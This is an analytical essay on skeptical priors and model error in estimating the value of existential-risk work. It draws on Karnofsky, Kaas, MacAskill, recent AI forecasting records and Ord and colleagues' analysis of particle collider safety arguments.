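Karnofsky's first reason for a skeptical prior, in GiveWell's 2011 post, was people's experience of what their own actions achieve. Kaas objected that these actions are a biased sample. People mostly see the effects they can trace to themselves, which tend to be small, and nobody has watched an effect last longer than a lifetime. Similarly, someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere can be fairly confident that the first swan they meet in the southern hemisphere will be white, but they can't put the odds at a million to one.

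Suppose a donor has looked at a million charities and found none extraordinary. The donor thinks there is a 1% chance that existential risk work is different in kind from those charities, and that if it is, one project in a hundred does what its estimate claims. Any one project then has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing what its estimate claims, however many ordinary charities the donor has seen. That is 500 times the chance at which the invented programme ties with the health charity.

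A normal prior fits the effectiveness of even ordinary charities badly. Shulman pointed out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, only one charity in tens of thousands would be more than four standard deviations above the median, and only one in hundreds of billions would be more than seven above. If the average charity has a value of zero, as in Karnofsky's example, a charity ten times as good as one at the 90th percentile is nearly 13 standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of about one in 10^37. Shulman thought that smallpox eradication would have a probability below one in 10^100 under this prior, so anyone who held it would have to conclude that the eradication was a hoax.

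Log-normal priors are much less vulnerable to this objection. *Model Stability in Intervention Assessment*, a post by a visiting fellow at MIRI, notes that the best of several hundred health programmes in one large survey looked 10,000 times as good as the worst. It adds that for existential risk work to save a life for 12.5 cents, an optimistic estimate, the work would have to beat a leading malaria-net charity by about as much as the charity beats the least effective health programmes. The post argues that anyone who accepts the gap between health programmes probably can't confidently rule out, in advance, a similar gap between existential risk work and the charity.

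But the same survey's estimate of the cost of deworming was wrong by a factor of about 96, and errors widen the range of any set of estimates. A log-normal curve fitted to that range would also assign very low probabilities to charities far above it. If a few hundred programmes span four orders of magnitude, their standard deviation is about 0.7 orders. A charity another four orders beyond the best of them is then more than eight standard deviations above the median, and the probability of one that good is below one in 10^17.

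This would be decisive if existential risk work belonged in the same class as health programmes, but there is good reason to think it doesn't. A health programme can't prevent more deaths than the disease causes, while a project that affects humanity's survival has no such limit. A wider class, such as all attempts to influence the far future, fits better but has hardly any measured results.

A plausible estimate of enormous benefits may itself be evidence about what kind of project a donor is considering, since few local charities could produce one. *Model Stability in Intervention Assessment* therefore argues that Karnofsky's model penalises extreme estimates too heavily, because it ignores this evidence. The evidence is weaker the more easily an analyst could produce the same estimate for a worthless project. When the stakes are astronomical, this is easy, since the analyst only has to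 assume some tiny reduction in risk.

### Past claims that came to nothing

Karnofsky also argued from history that rough calculations would have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which turned out to be that valuable. Kaas suggested some possible examples: religious promises about the afterlife, schemes for permanent social change, and attempts to intervene in nuclear arms races.

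A short list of failed projects is weak evidence if their backers claimed only a modest chance of success for each. If five projects each had a 10% chance, all five would fail 59% of the time. It would take 44 failures in a row to favour "these projects never work" over "they work one time in ten" by 100 to 1. If a programme's backers claim it cuts a risk by one in a million, no feasible record could show whether they are right, because the outcome would nearly always be the same either way.

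Critics sometimes treat the small probability as suspicious in itself. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* uses aviation as a counterexample. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet people admire pilots who practise for emergencies they will probably never face. The comparison shows that work on remote risks can be sensible. It is less useful for judging a particular estimate of existential risk, because airlines can count crashes over millions of flights and learn which precautions work, while existential risk work has no comparable record.

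### Opportunities that someone would have taken

If a $20 bill has been lying on a busy pavement all day, it is probably not real, because someone would have picked it up. Karnofsky has similarly argued that if a charity could do vast good cheaply, other people would probably have funded it already.

Financial markets remove bargains because traders profit from finding them. This argument for skepticism is weaker for existential risk work, because future generations can't pay for their own survival and nobody earns a comparable profit by protecting them. It still has some force, because people did fund the search for asteroids large enough to cause extinction, which was a remarkable bargain. By Kaas's rough figures, such an asteroid strikes once every hundred million years, and about $100 million of searching ruled out an imminent impact. Each $10,000 therefore saved about one living person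 in expectation, along with one ten-billionth of humanity's future.

If AI risk work is better still, there should be a reason others have neglected it, and Kaas offered several. Experts disagreed about whether the problem existed, understanding it required knowledge of many fields, and it sounded absurd. Governments that prepare for small asteroids also learn about large ones, but they may learn little about human-level AI from weaker computer programs. Kaas conceded that these facts are also evidence that there is no problem.

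A version of this argument misled the journalist Dylan Matthews, who attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and then criticised its focus on AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews, who now works for the funder Coefficient Giving, recalls assuming that if AI were so important, computer scientists would issue joint warnings and insurers would prepare for a shock. Those institutions turned out to be worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had thought, so their silence was weak evidence about AI's importance. The argument about neglected opportunities still becomes stronger as more people look for them.

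### The charity doomsday argument

Shulman turned the skeptical prior against itself in what he called the "charity doomsday argument":

1. If humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving to build a lasting civilisation, some charitable projects, such as asteroid tracking, are immensely cost-effective.
2. According to a normal or log-normal prior, it is overwhelmingly probable that no charitable project is immensely cost-effective.
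3. Humanity is therefore almost certainly heading for extinction, stagnation or some other cramped future.

It is absurd to infer this conclusion from data about charities, and Shulman took this as a reason to reject the prior. Karnofsky instead rejected the first step of the argument. Someone can expect a long future because they think the risk of extinction is low. They can also think the risk is high but will be reduced by a great many small actions, by a future charity, or by projects that are certain to be funded whatever any one donor does.

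Asteroid tracking fits this last description if governments would have paid for the search anyway. In that case, a private donation to the search was not immensely valuable, even though the search itself was. Shulman's argument is effective against a prior that makes enormous benefits nearly impossible, but not against one on which such benefits exist and the next donation seldom determines whether they are achieved.

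### Priors on special influence

Hanson's argument that only about one in N people can decide the fate of N others would justify a very low prior, but it seems to make people's beliefs depend on their own role. The argument does not apply in the same way to a bystander who overhears the mugger, because the bystander has no power over the victims. The bystander might then think the threat far more probable than the person being mugged does, although both heard the same words.

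Hanson's prior also makes humanity's apparent position surprising, because people alive today seem to be near the start of an immense future that they could help to secure or destroy. Kaas thought that anyone who accepts the prior should take seriously the ways this appearance could be false. A later civilisation may be simulating us, interstellar settlement may be impossible, or some future technology may make extinction almost inevitable. Kaas asked skeptics to say which explanation they favoured and how much it reduced the stakes.

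MacAskill proposed a prior over times instead of people. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he examined the claim that this century is the most influential ever. He measures a period's influence by the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, so influence depends on what people know as well as what is at stake.

To set the prior, MacAskill assumed that civilisation could last at most a trillion years, since star formation will have ended by then, and gave it a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. Its expected lifespan is then a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, this century has a one in a million chance, or one in 100,000 if only the first tenth are candidates. He called the calculation very rough, and later restated the prior as 1/n for a civilisation that lasts n centuries.

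Raising the probability from one in 100,000 to one in ten takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. MacAskill estimates that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a ratio of about 3. The case for this century being decisive rests on informal arguments about AI and extinction. People in other periods, such as the Reformation or the world wars, would also have had reasons to think their own time decisive. If one century in a hundred would have had evidence that seemed equally strong, the ratio is at most 100, and the probability rises to no more than about one in 1,000.

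Ord replied that the prior should favor earlier centuries instead of being uniform, because a catastrophe, or an event that permanently fixes humanity's values, can leave nothing for later centuries to decide. Laplace's rule of succession provides one such prior. After n periods without an event, it gives the event a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next period. The table applies MacAskill's likelihood ratio of 100 to his own prior and to two versions of Laplace's.

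| Basis of the prior | Prior for this century | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| No decisive event in 2,000 centuries of human existence | 1 in 2,002 | 5% |
| No decisive event in 100 centuries since farming began | 1 in 102 | 50% |

The same evidence therefore supports anything from a very low probability to an even chance, and neither starting date for Laplace's rule is obviously right. A uniform prior also makes it surprising that we live so early. If civilisation lasts a million centuries, the chance of being in the first 2,000 is 0.2%, yet nobody needs extraordinary evidence to accept that humanity is about 2,000 centuries old. MacAskill himself counts our early position as evidence of unusual influence, but he doesn't think it is enough.

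*The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) criticises both of MacAskill's main arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in his definition of influence. MacAskill's second argument is that influence has increased over time, so the most influential period may still be ahead. He would prefer an altruist in 1600 to have passed money on to the present rather than spent it trying to shape the far future, and people in later centuries may wish we had passed ours on to them.

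Even if MacAskill's prior is right, it does little to strengthen the case for the health charity. Suppose the $10 million programme is worthless unless this is the most influential century. A probability of one in 1,000 still leaves it 5,000 times as good as the health charity. MacAskill similarly wrote that a 0.1% credence might still justify significant spending on such work. His prior matters more to someone who could invest the money instead of spending it now. According to MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), a fund earning 5% a year after inflation grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. Its future owners could do more good with it unless opportunities today are unusually good or the fund is likely to be lost.

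### How much evidence a tiny prior needs

Kaas devised a thought experiment to show how extreme some skeptical priors are. A magic coin always lands heads if astronomical stakes are real and people can affect them, and is fair if not. Kaas asked whether dozens of heads in a row would change a skeptic's mind. If so, the skeptic's prior is not low enough to cancel the stakes.

Each head doubles the odds. Someone who would reach even odds after 22 heads started at about one in 4 million, which is roughly where the invented programme ties with the health charity. Someone who would need 30 heads started at about one in a billion, and can consistently reject the programme. The test is harder to pass when the stakes are larger. With Bostrom's 10^52 future lives, the same programme looks 5 × 10^42 times as good as the charity, and a skeptic could consistently reject it only if they would need about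 142 heads to reach even odds.

Karnofsky replied that assigning a claim a tiny probability is different from being highly confident that it is false. Suppose someone generates a random integer between 1 and 10^100. At least one integer in that range has a prior probability of 10^−100 or less. If the person reports that number, most listeners would immediately think it more likely than not that it was the one generated. A single observation can therefore overturn a low prior that was reasonable.

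The report is convincing because someone who was lying or mistaken would almost never have picked that particular number. MacAskill makes the same distinction with a pack of cards. Every order is equally unlikely after a fair shuffle, but a player who deals the cards in perfect sequence should suspect that nobody shuffled them. A claim that a cheap programme will save billions of lives resembles the perfect sequence, because wishful thinking and bad inputs often lead to such claims. If faulty reasoning would produce an equally persuasive case 1% of the time, hearing the case can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 100.

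### Ordinary aid also affects the far future

Karnofsky's main reply to Kaas was that his prior describes how good an action is relative to other possible actions, and doesn't assign an extremely low probability to any particular event, such as humanity's survival. Suppose one action has a 10^−10 chance of saving 10^30 lives and another has a 50% chance of saving one. A donor could overstate the advantage of the first by overrating its chance of success, but also by overlooking what the second might lead to. Someone whose life is saved goes on to help others, and some of those effects might reach the far future.

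Karnofsky also expected that arguments nobody had yet considered would narrow such gaps more often than widen them. He didn't think this ruled out work on existential risk, and said he and Kaas agreed on that. A charity in this field should make a strong case that it is likely to have an effect, instead of relying on the size of the stakes.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had discussed these questions with Karnofsky, suggested two refinements. The prior should cover all the good an action does, including its long-run ripple effects, and it should describe the good that a careful person could have expected from the evidence available at the time. Under the second refinement, the success of smallpox eradication doesn't by itself refute a narrow prior, just as a sharp rise in one share doesn't show that investors had mispriced it. Shulman would need to show that the benefits were foreseeable.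 Beckstead thought that including ripple effects also answered the charity doomsday argument, because a prior that allows ordinary actions to shape the future doesn't imply that the future will be small.

Kaas tried to estimate one ripple effect, in which saving lives in poor countries speeds up economic growth and brings space settlement forward. The calculation has three steps:

1. A country of 100 million people changes the date of space settlement by one month, so an average person there changes it by one part in 1.2 billion of a year.
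2. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay puts about one galaxy in 6 billion permanently out of reach.
3. Saving one life is therefore worth about as much to the far future as reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 7 × 10^18.

For $10 million, the health charity saves 2,000 lives, which, counting ripple effects, benefits the far future as much as reducing existential risk by about 3 in 10^16. The invented programme's claimed reduction is one in a million, so its effect on the far future is nearly 4 billion times as large. This advantage is huge but doesn't grow with the number of future lives, because a larger future raises the value of both options by the same proportion. If the charity's ripple effects are left out, the programme's advantage with 10^52 future lives becomes a factor of 5 × 10^42.

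Effects on safety could narrow the gap much further. Suppose the 8 billion people alive today contribute equally to humanity's chance of survival and together add one percentage point to it. Saving 2,000 of them then adds 2.5 parts in a billion to that chance, and the programme is only 400 times as good as saving them. The one percentage point is invented, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Kaas noted that growth might make society more stable or might bring dangerous technologies sooner.

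Kaas accepted that the differences were no longer astronomical once ripple effects were included, but still guessed that direct work on existential risk would do more good. Kaas reasoned that few people were doing this work, so easy opportunities probably remained, and that it would be a strange coincidence if saving lives in poor countries were also the best way to make humanity safer. Beckstead was unsure whether narrowly targeted projects beat broad ones. This version of Karnofsky's prior is much easier to defend than one that makes large effects nearly impossible. It also discounts existential risk work less, since a 400-fold advantage remains in the last example.

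### The record on AI

Matthews's change of mind was about how much AI would matter, and forecasters now have a track record on that question. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance of this by December 2027.

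Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Forecasters did better in other reviews. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median forecasts for that year were fairly close. For example, respondents expected AI to score 40% on a very hard mathematics test, and it scored 40.7%. Some forecasters also overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of extremely rapid progress and found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

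This record counts against dismissing a claim about AI because it sounds extreme or because established institutions don't share it. It is weaker evidence about extreme claims in general, because a reference class that includes only AI would leave out groups like the Extropians, earlier futurists mentioned by Matthews whose speculation often went badly wrong.

Faster AI progress mainly affects the chance of catastrophe in the formula for expected lives per dollar. A skeptic whose estimate of the chance that AI would transform society within a few decades rose from 2% to 60% might multiply the estimated risk by 30. The share of that risk that a particular grant removes is a separate input, which forecasts of AI capabilities don't measure. Rapid progress could reduce that share by leaving less time for research or attracting so much money that the next grant adds little. In a discussion of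 *The AI people have been right a lot*, one commenter described a huge update about the trajectory of AI, but called the safety community's effect on the risk "a different debate".

Some of that effect may have been harmful. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj argues that people who worried about AI helped build it. For instance, Amodei and Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, and it proved essential for turning language models into useful assistants. henryaj admits that all this might have happened without them.

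The possibility of harm can reduce an estimate far more than doubts about AI's importance can. Suppose the $10 million programme has a 51% chance of cutting the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected value falls by 98%, though it remains 100,000 times as good as the health charity. If the probabilities are reversed, the programme does enormous harm in expectation, and that harm grows with the stakes.

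## The chance that an argument is flawed

A skeptical prior depends on a view about how much good actions usually do. Even without such a view, there is reason to distrust an extreme figure, because whoever calculated it may have made a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008; published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked out how this possibility affects estimates of very small risks. Their test case was the safety studies that physicists wrote for new particle colliders after critics suggested that the machines might destroy the Earth.

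Suppose a safety study puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the chance of catastrophe if the study's argument is sound. No argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, so readers have to do that separately. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The study provides only P(X | A). In the paper's example, the argument looks very solid and has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

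The formula is a weighted average, so the result always lies between P(X | A) and P(X | not A). The table holds both one-in-1,000 figures fixed and varies only the published figure.

| Probability given by the study | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

Lowering the published figure below one in a billion therefore makes almost no difference, and even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible leaves a risk of one in a million. This remaining risk matters only when the stakes are very high. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, but the same extra chance of a house fire is negligible.

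Doubt about an argument can lower a probability instead of raising it, as it does slightly in the top row. But when a study gives a figure of one in a billion, doubt is likely to raise it, because almost any other figure would be higher. For the same reason, doubt lowers a probability close to certainty and can lower a very large estimate of the good an action does.

### Theory, model and calculation

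Risk analysts usually distinguish parameter uncertainty, which concerns the numbers in a model, from model uncertainty, which concerns the choice of model. Ord and colleagues found this distinction too crude because it leaves out mistakes in the calculation and failures of the underlying theory, and does not account for errors that nobody has noticed. For example, an analyst who averages the results of three climate models has not allowed for a bug that all three share.

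They instead call an argument sound if its theory is adequate (T), its model is adequate (M) and its calculations are correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might use Newtonian mechanics as the theory. The model adds the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the Earth, and specifies which other planets to include. The calculation then gives the chance of a collision. A theory is adequate if it is accurate enough for the purpose, even if it is not strictly true. Newtonian mechanics meets this standard for many problems. The formula assumes that mistakes in the calculation are independent of failures in the theory and the model. If each of the three parts has a 1% chance of failing, the whole argument has a nearly 3% chance of failing.

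A calculation error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Software from the contractor Lockheed Martin produced output in imperial units, but the NASA software that used this output was written for metric units. The swapped entries in the deworming spreadsheet were a similar mistake.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of model failure. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

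The paper's example of theory failure is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. Kelvin calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool, and the paper attributes his error to radioactive heating, which was then unknown. But as Stevenson (2010) explains in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, Kelvin's main error was to assume that heat leaves the Earth only by conduction. John Perry had shown in 1895, before the discovery of radioactivity, that convection inside the Earth would invalidate the estimate. Kelvin's mistake was therefore mostly in the model. The caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, is a clearer case of theory failure. The poor choice of example hardly weakens the paper's case, because it is itself the kind of unnoticed mistake the paper describes.

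### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful people get things wrong. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, either because they don't need to be or because nobody notices the flaw, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors.

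Hospital dosing errors give some evidence of how often people get simple arithmetic wrong. Across several studies, the median error rate in drug charts was about 5%, and 15% to 40% of the errors concerned the dose, so staff got roughly 1% to 2% of doses wrong. Risk analysts have more time to check their work and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they were many orders of magnitude more reliable, and considered one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess. They also cited a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, and audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets.

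The formula uses the chance of a mistake serious enough to invalidate the conclusion, and none of these rates measures exactly that. Most of the flawed statistics came from rounding and transcription errors, which often leave a paper's conclusion intact. Most of the evidence also comes from medicine, and physicists may be more careful. But a precise rate is not necessary. If catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance when the argument is flawed, a flaw rate of one in a million is enough to double a published risk of one in a billion.

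Expert reviewers can miss even simple mistakes. In 2007, a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful particle collider, exploded during a test. The director of the laboratory that built the magnet said that the designers had missed "some very simple balance of forces" and that nobody had caught the mistake in four engineering reviews. The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts this in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

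### Flaws in the collider safety studies

Before the LHC, people debated the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, which collides gold nuclei. The most discussed danger was a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. People also worried about black holes and vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light.

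Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars are still there. One team considered collisions in open space. Any dangerous strangelets from these collisions would eventually end up inside new stars and make them explode, so the number of supernovae that astronomers see limits how often such strangelets can form. In 1999 the team put the risk from RHIC below two in a billion per year.

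Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The risk from a flawed argument then exceeds the published limit unless P(X | not A) is below about one in 1.5 million.

The physicist Adrian Kent had already questioned these arguments in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), pointing out that a limit on a risk deserves no more confidence than the assumptions behind it. For example, strangelets might last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before they could reach a star. Another team's argument, based on the survival of the Moon, treated collisions involving iron as equivalent to collisions between gold nuclei. If only collisions between gold or similarly heavy nuclei count, the Moon's survival provides no useful limit.

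Kent also thought the published limits were much less reassuring than physicists had suggested. A limit of two in a billion per year allows a risk of two in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) calculated that a risk at that limit would mean 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. The 1999 team had written that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but at the limit it would probably destroy the Earth within that time. Kent's paper also contained a mistake, overstating one of the other team's limits by a factor of two, which Kent corrected in 2015 after a query from Johnson.

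Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) described a more basic problem in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however common planet-destroying disasters are, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that they are rare. The survival of other planets and stars is better evidence, because we could have seen them destroyed. But this evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, which would reach us at the same moment as the first sign of it.

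Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a limit that avoids this problem. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such a disaster strikes any given place less than once in a billion years. RHIC's safety reviewers had estimated that nature would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

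This correction was also flawed. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that most of these disasters can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If they strike at a constant rate from then on, early and late planets are equally likely to survive for any given time, so the Earth's age is no evidence about the risk. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent also noted that, on cautious assumptions, nature might trigger disasters only ten times as often as a collider, which would raise the limit from one in a trillion to one in ten billion.

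Ord and colleagues considered it important that experts had missed a significant flaw for five years. This is evidence that P(not A) is not tiny, but it does not show that P(X | not A) is large. Kent stressed that the gaps did not affect the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets, and that the true risk might well be zero.

### The 0.15% limit

Ord and colleagues then asked what it would take for the LHC to be acceptably safe. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires

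P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10^−7

"Probing the Improbable" assumes, generously by its own account, that only one argument in 10,000 as good as the LHC's contains a serious error. The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, P(X | not A), then has to be below 0.15%, or below 0.015% if one such argument in 1,000 is flawed. The paper calls these numbers illustrative, but finds no plausible combination that meets the limit without substantial further argument.

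Their limit counts only people now alive. If 10^16 future lives are also at stake, as in Bostrom's estimate for Earth alone, P(X | not A) would have to be below about one in a billion to keep expected deaths within the limit of 1,000.

The conclusion depends on whether 0.15% is a bold figure. A strangelet disaster requires, among other things, that strange matter is stable, that negatively charged strangelets can be stable, and that a collider can make them. Theory counts against all three. If each still had a 10% chance after the safety argument failed, the chance of all three would be 0.1%, which is already below the limit. Similarly, physicists expected the LHC to make black holes only if certain speculative theories were true, and if our understanding of black holes is badly wrong, the LHC may not make any.

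Multiplying the three chances could be too optimistic, because one mistake in the underlying physics might make all three conditions more likely at once. Ord and colleagues accepted that someone might be able to justify a figure below 0.15%, but they objected to going ahead before anyone had done so.

### Courts and the collider's safe record

Several people sued to stop the LHC, but when Johnson (2009) wrote *The Black Hole Case*, courts had dismissed the lawsuits on jurisdictional grounds without ruling on the merits. Johnson wanted to give judges a way to assess such risks without settling the physics. Judges could ask whether the theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might be faulty, and whether the scientists might have been credulous, negligent or biased.

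Johnson later used the error rates collected by Ord and colleagues to suggest something like a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that the LHC safety assessment was in error. The first figure rests on a slight misreading of the evidence, because 11% of statistical results were flawed, not 11% of articles. Johnson treated both figures as upper limits on the risk of disaster, which also depends on P(X | not A), and acknowledged that a flawed assessment would not make the collider dangerous.

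Johnson's main evidence was how often the safety argument had changed:

- In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might.
- In 2003, a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, concluded that any black holes would quickly evaporate through a process called Hawking radiation.
- In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation called that process into question.
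- In 2008, a new study relied on observations of stars instead.

Even scientists who check their work honestly have been too confident in arguments they later revised. The people who assessed the LHC's safety also had ties to CERN, and one of CERN's senior theorists called the reviews "a foregone conclusion". Johnson advised courts to take such pressures into account and to be more wary of complicated safety arguments than of simple ones, because complicated arguments leave more room for biased judgement.

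The LHC has run since 2008 without destroying the Earth, but this is weak evidence about whether the risk was acceptable. Even if the risk had been one in 1,000 per year, ten safe years would have been 99% likely. A one-in-a-million risk would be practically impossible to distinguish from no risk. Some disasters might also take a long time to become apparent. Johnson notes that, according to the 2008 study, a stable black hole could take 300,000 years to consume the Earth if space has one extra dimension.

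### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The writer Scott Alexander (2010) generalized the idea in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He distinguished the probability that an argument or model produces from the confidence a person should have after considering how far to trust it. In his example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Programmers introduce serious bugs far more often than one time in a billion, so nobody should be that confident of the result. If there is a 1% chance that the model is worthless, and the race would look even without it, the incumbent's chance is 99.5%.

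Any doubt about the model moves the probability back toward 50%, because without the model there would be no reason to go above that. This holds even if a bug could just as easily have made the model's figure too low. In Ord's formula, P(X | not A) corresponds to this 50%. It is what a person would believe without the argument, much like the prior in Karnofsky's method.

If there is a 1% chance that a safety argument is worthless, the argument can lower the estimated chance of disaster by at most a factor of 100. Some people in online discussions cited cosmic rays to put the chance of an LHC disaster as low as one in 10^25. That figure might be reasonable if the argument is sound, but the argument relies on premises, such as the similarity of natural and artificial collisions, that nobody can be nearly so sure of.

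Very small probabilities can still be right. In a fair lottery with a billion tickets, each ticket has a one in a billion chance of winning. If the lottery is rigged, there is no reason to think it favours any particular ticket. P(X | not A) is therefore also about one in a billion, so doubt about the argument does not change the estimate.

### Adding independent arguments

No argument is completely free of doubt, but Ord and colleagues wrote that a second, independent argument reduces the risk that remains because the first might be flawed. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when the arguments are flawed is one in 1,000, adding the second argument lowers the remaining risk from one in a million to one in a billion.

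They thought the 2008 study of black holes was a good example of this approach because it gave three arguments for safety. Several physical theories imply that small black holes would quickly decay. If they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have become trapped in the Earth long ago and done visible damage. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

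But arguments often fail for the same reason. Kent warned that the theoretical and observational cases for RHIC's safety were not independent, because interpreting the observations required the same physics. Suppose each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and a tenth of that chance comes from a mistake they all share. Adding a second argument reduces the chance that both fail to about one in 10,000. Further arguments barely reduce it, because the shared mistake would make them fail too.

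Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that even a surprisingly low rate of shared failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. One of their cases is testing whether large numbers are prime for use in cryptography. A common test wrongly passes a composite number at most one time in four, so in theory 40 independent rounds reduce the chance of error to about 10^−24. But if a computer fault that makes the test pass everything has a one in 10^13 chance of occurring, no number of rounds can reduce the chance of error below that. Gunn and colleagues found that some analyses underestimated this kind of error by a factor of up to 2^80, or about 10^24.

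Too much agreement can reduce confidence. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect from a police line-up 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, and that there is a 1% chance the line-up is so badly arranged that everyone picks the suspect. The table shows how strongly unanimous identifications support guilt.

| Witnesses who all pick the suspect | Likelihood ratio in favour of guilt |
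|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

Ten honest witnesses would very rarely all identify the same suspect, even a guilty one, so their agreement mostly suggests a bad line-up. Someone who began with even odds of guilt would be 95% confident after three witnesses agreed but only 62% confident after ten did.

It therefore helps to use checks that could fail in different ways. Ord and colleagues recommended that others repeat the calculations independently, that analysts test their models against smaller and more common accidents, and that a "red team" try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" assesses it objectively. Kent had written the 2000 paper as this kind of devil's advocate.

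### Dropping a pencil, and doubting the paper

Ord and colleagues argued that even if no argument can completely rule out disaster, this is no reason to avoid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way that dropping it could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out. The collider is different because its critics had described specific ways it could cause a disaster.

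A supporter of the collider could still argue that not running it also has risks. Kent accepted that the research might lead to an unforeseen discovery that saves a great many lives, and that even a small chance of this could offset a small chance of catastrophe. The research could equally lead to something harmful. Kent thought such an argument might justify taking the risk, but could not support the defenders' claim that the risk was negligible.

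Ord and colleagues also applied their argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety studies at face value. The one-in-a-billion estimate then becomes

0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6 ≈ 10^−7

This is a tenth of their own figure but still 100 times the published one. They concluded that even serious doubt about their method should not move anyone more than an order of magnitude from its results. That holds for doubts of up to 90%, but someone 99% sure that they are wrong would arrive at about one in 100 million, which is a hundredth of their figure and still ten times the published one.

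## Model error when the estimate is very large

Ord's formula also works for the value of an action, with A still meaning that the argument is sound:

expected value = P(A) × (value if sound) + P(not A) × (value if flawed)

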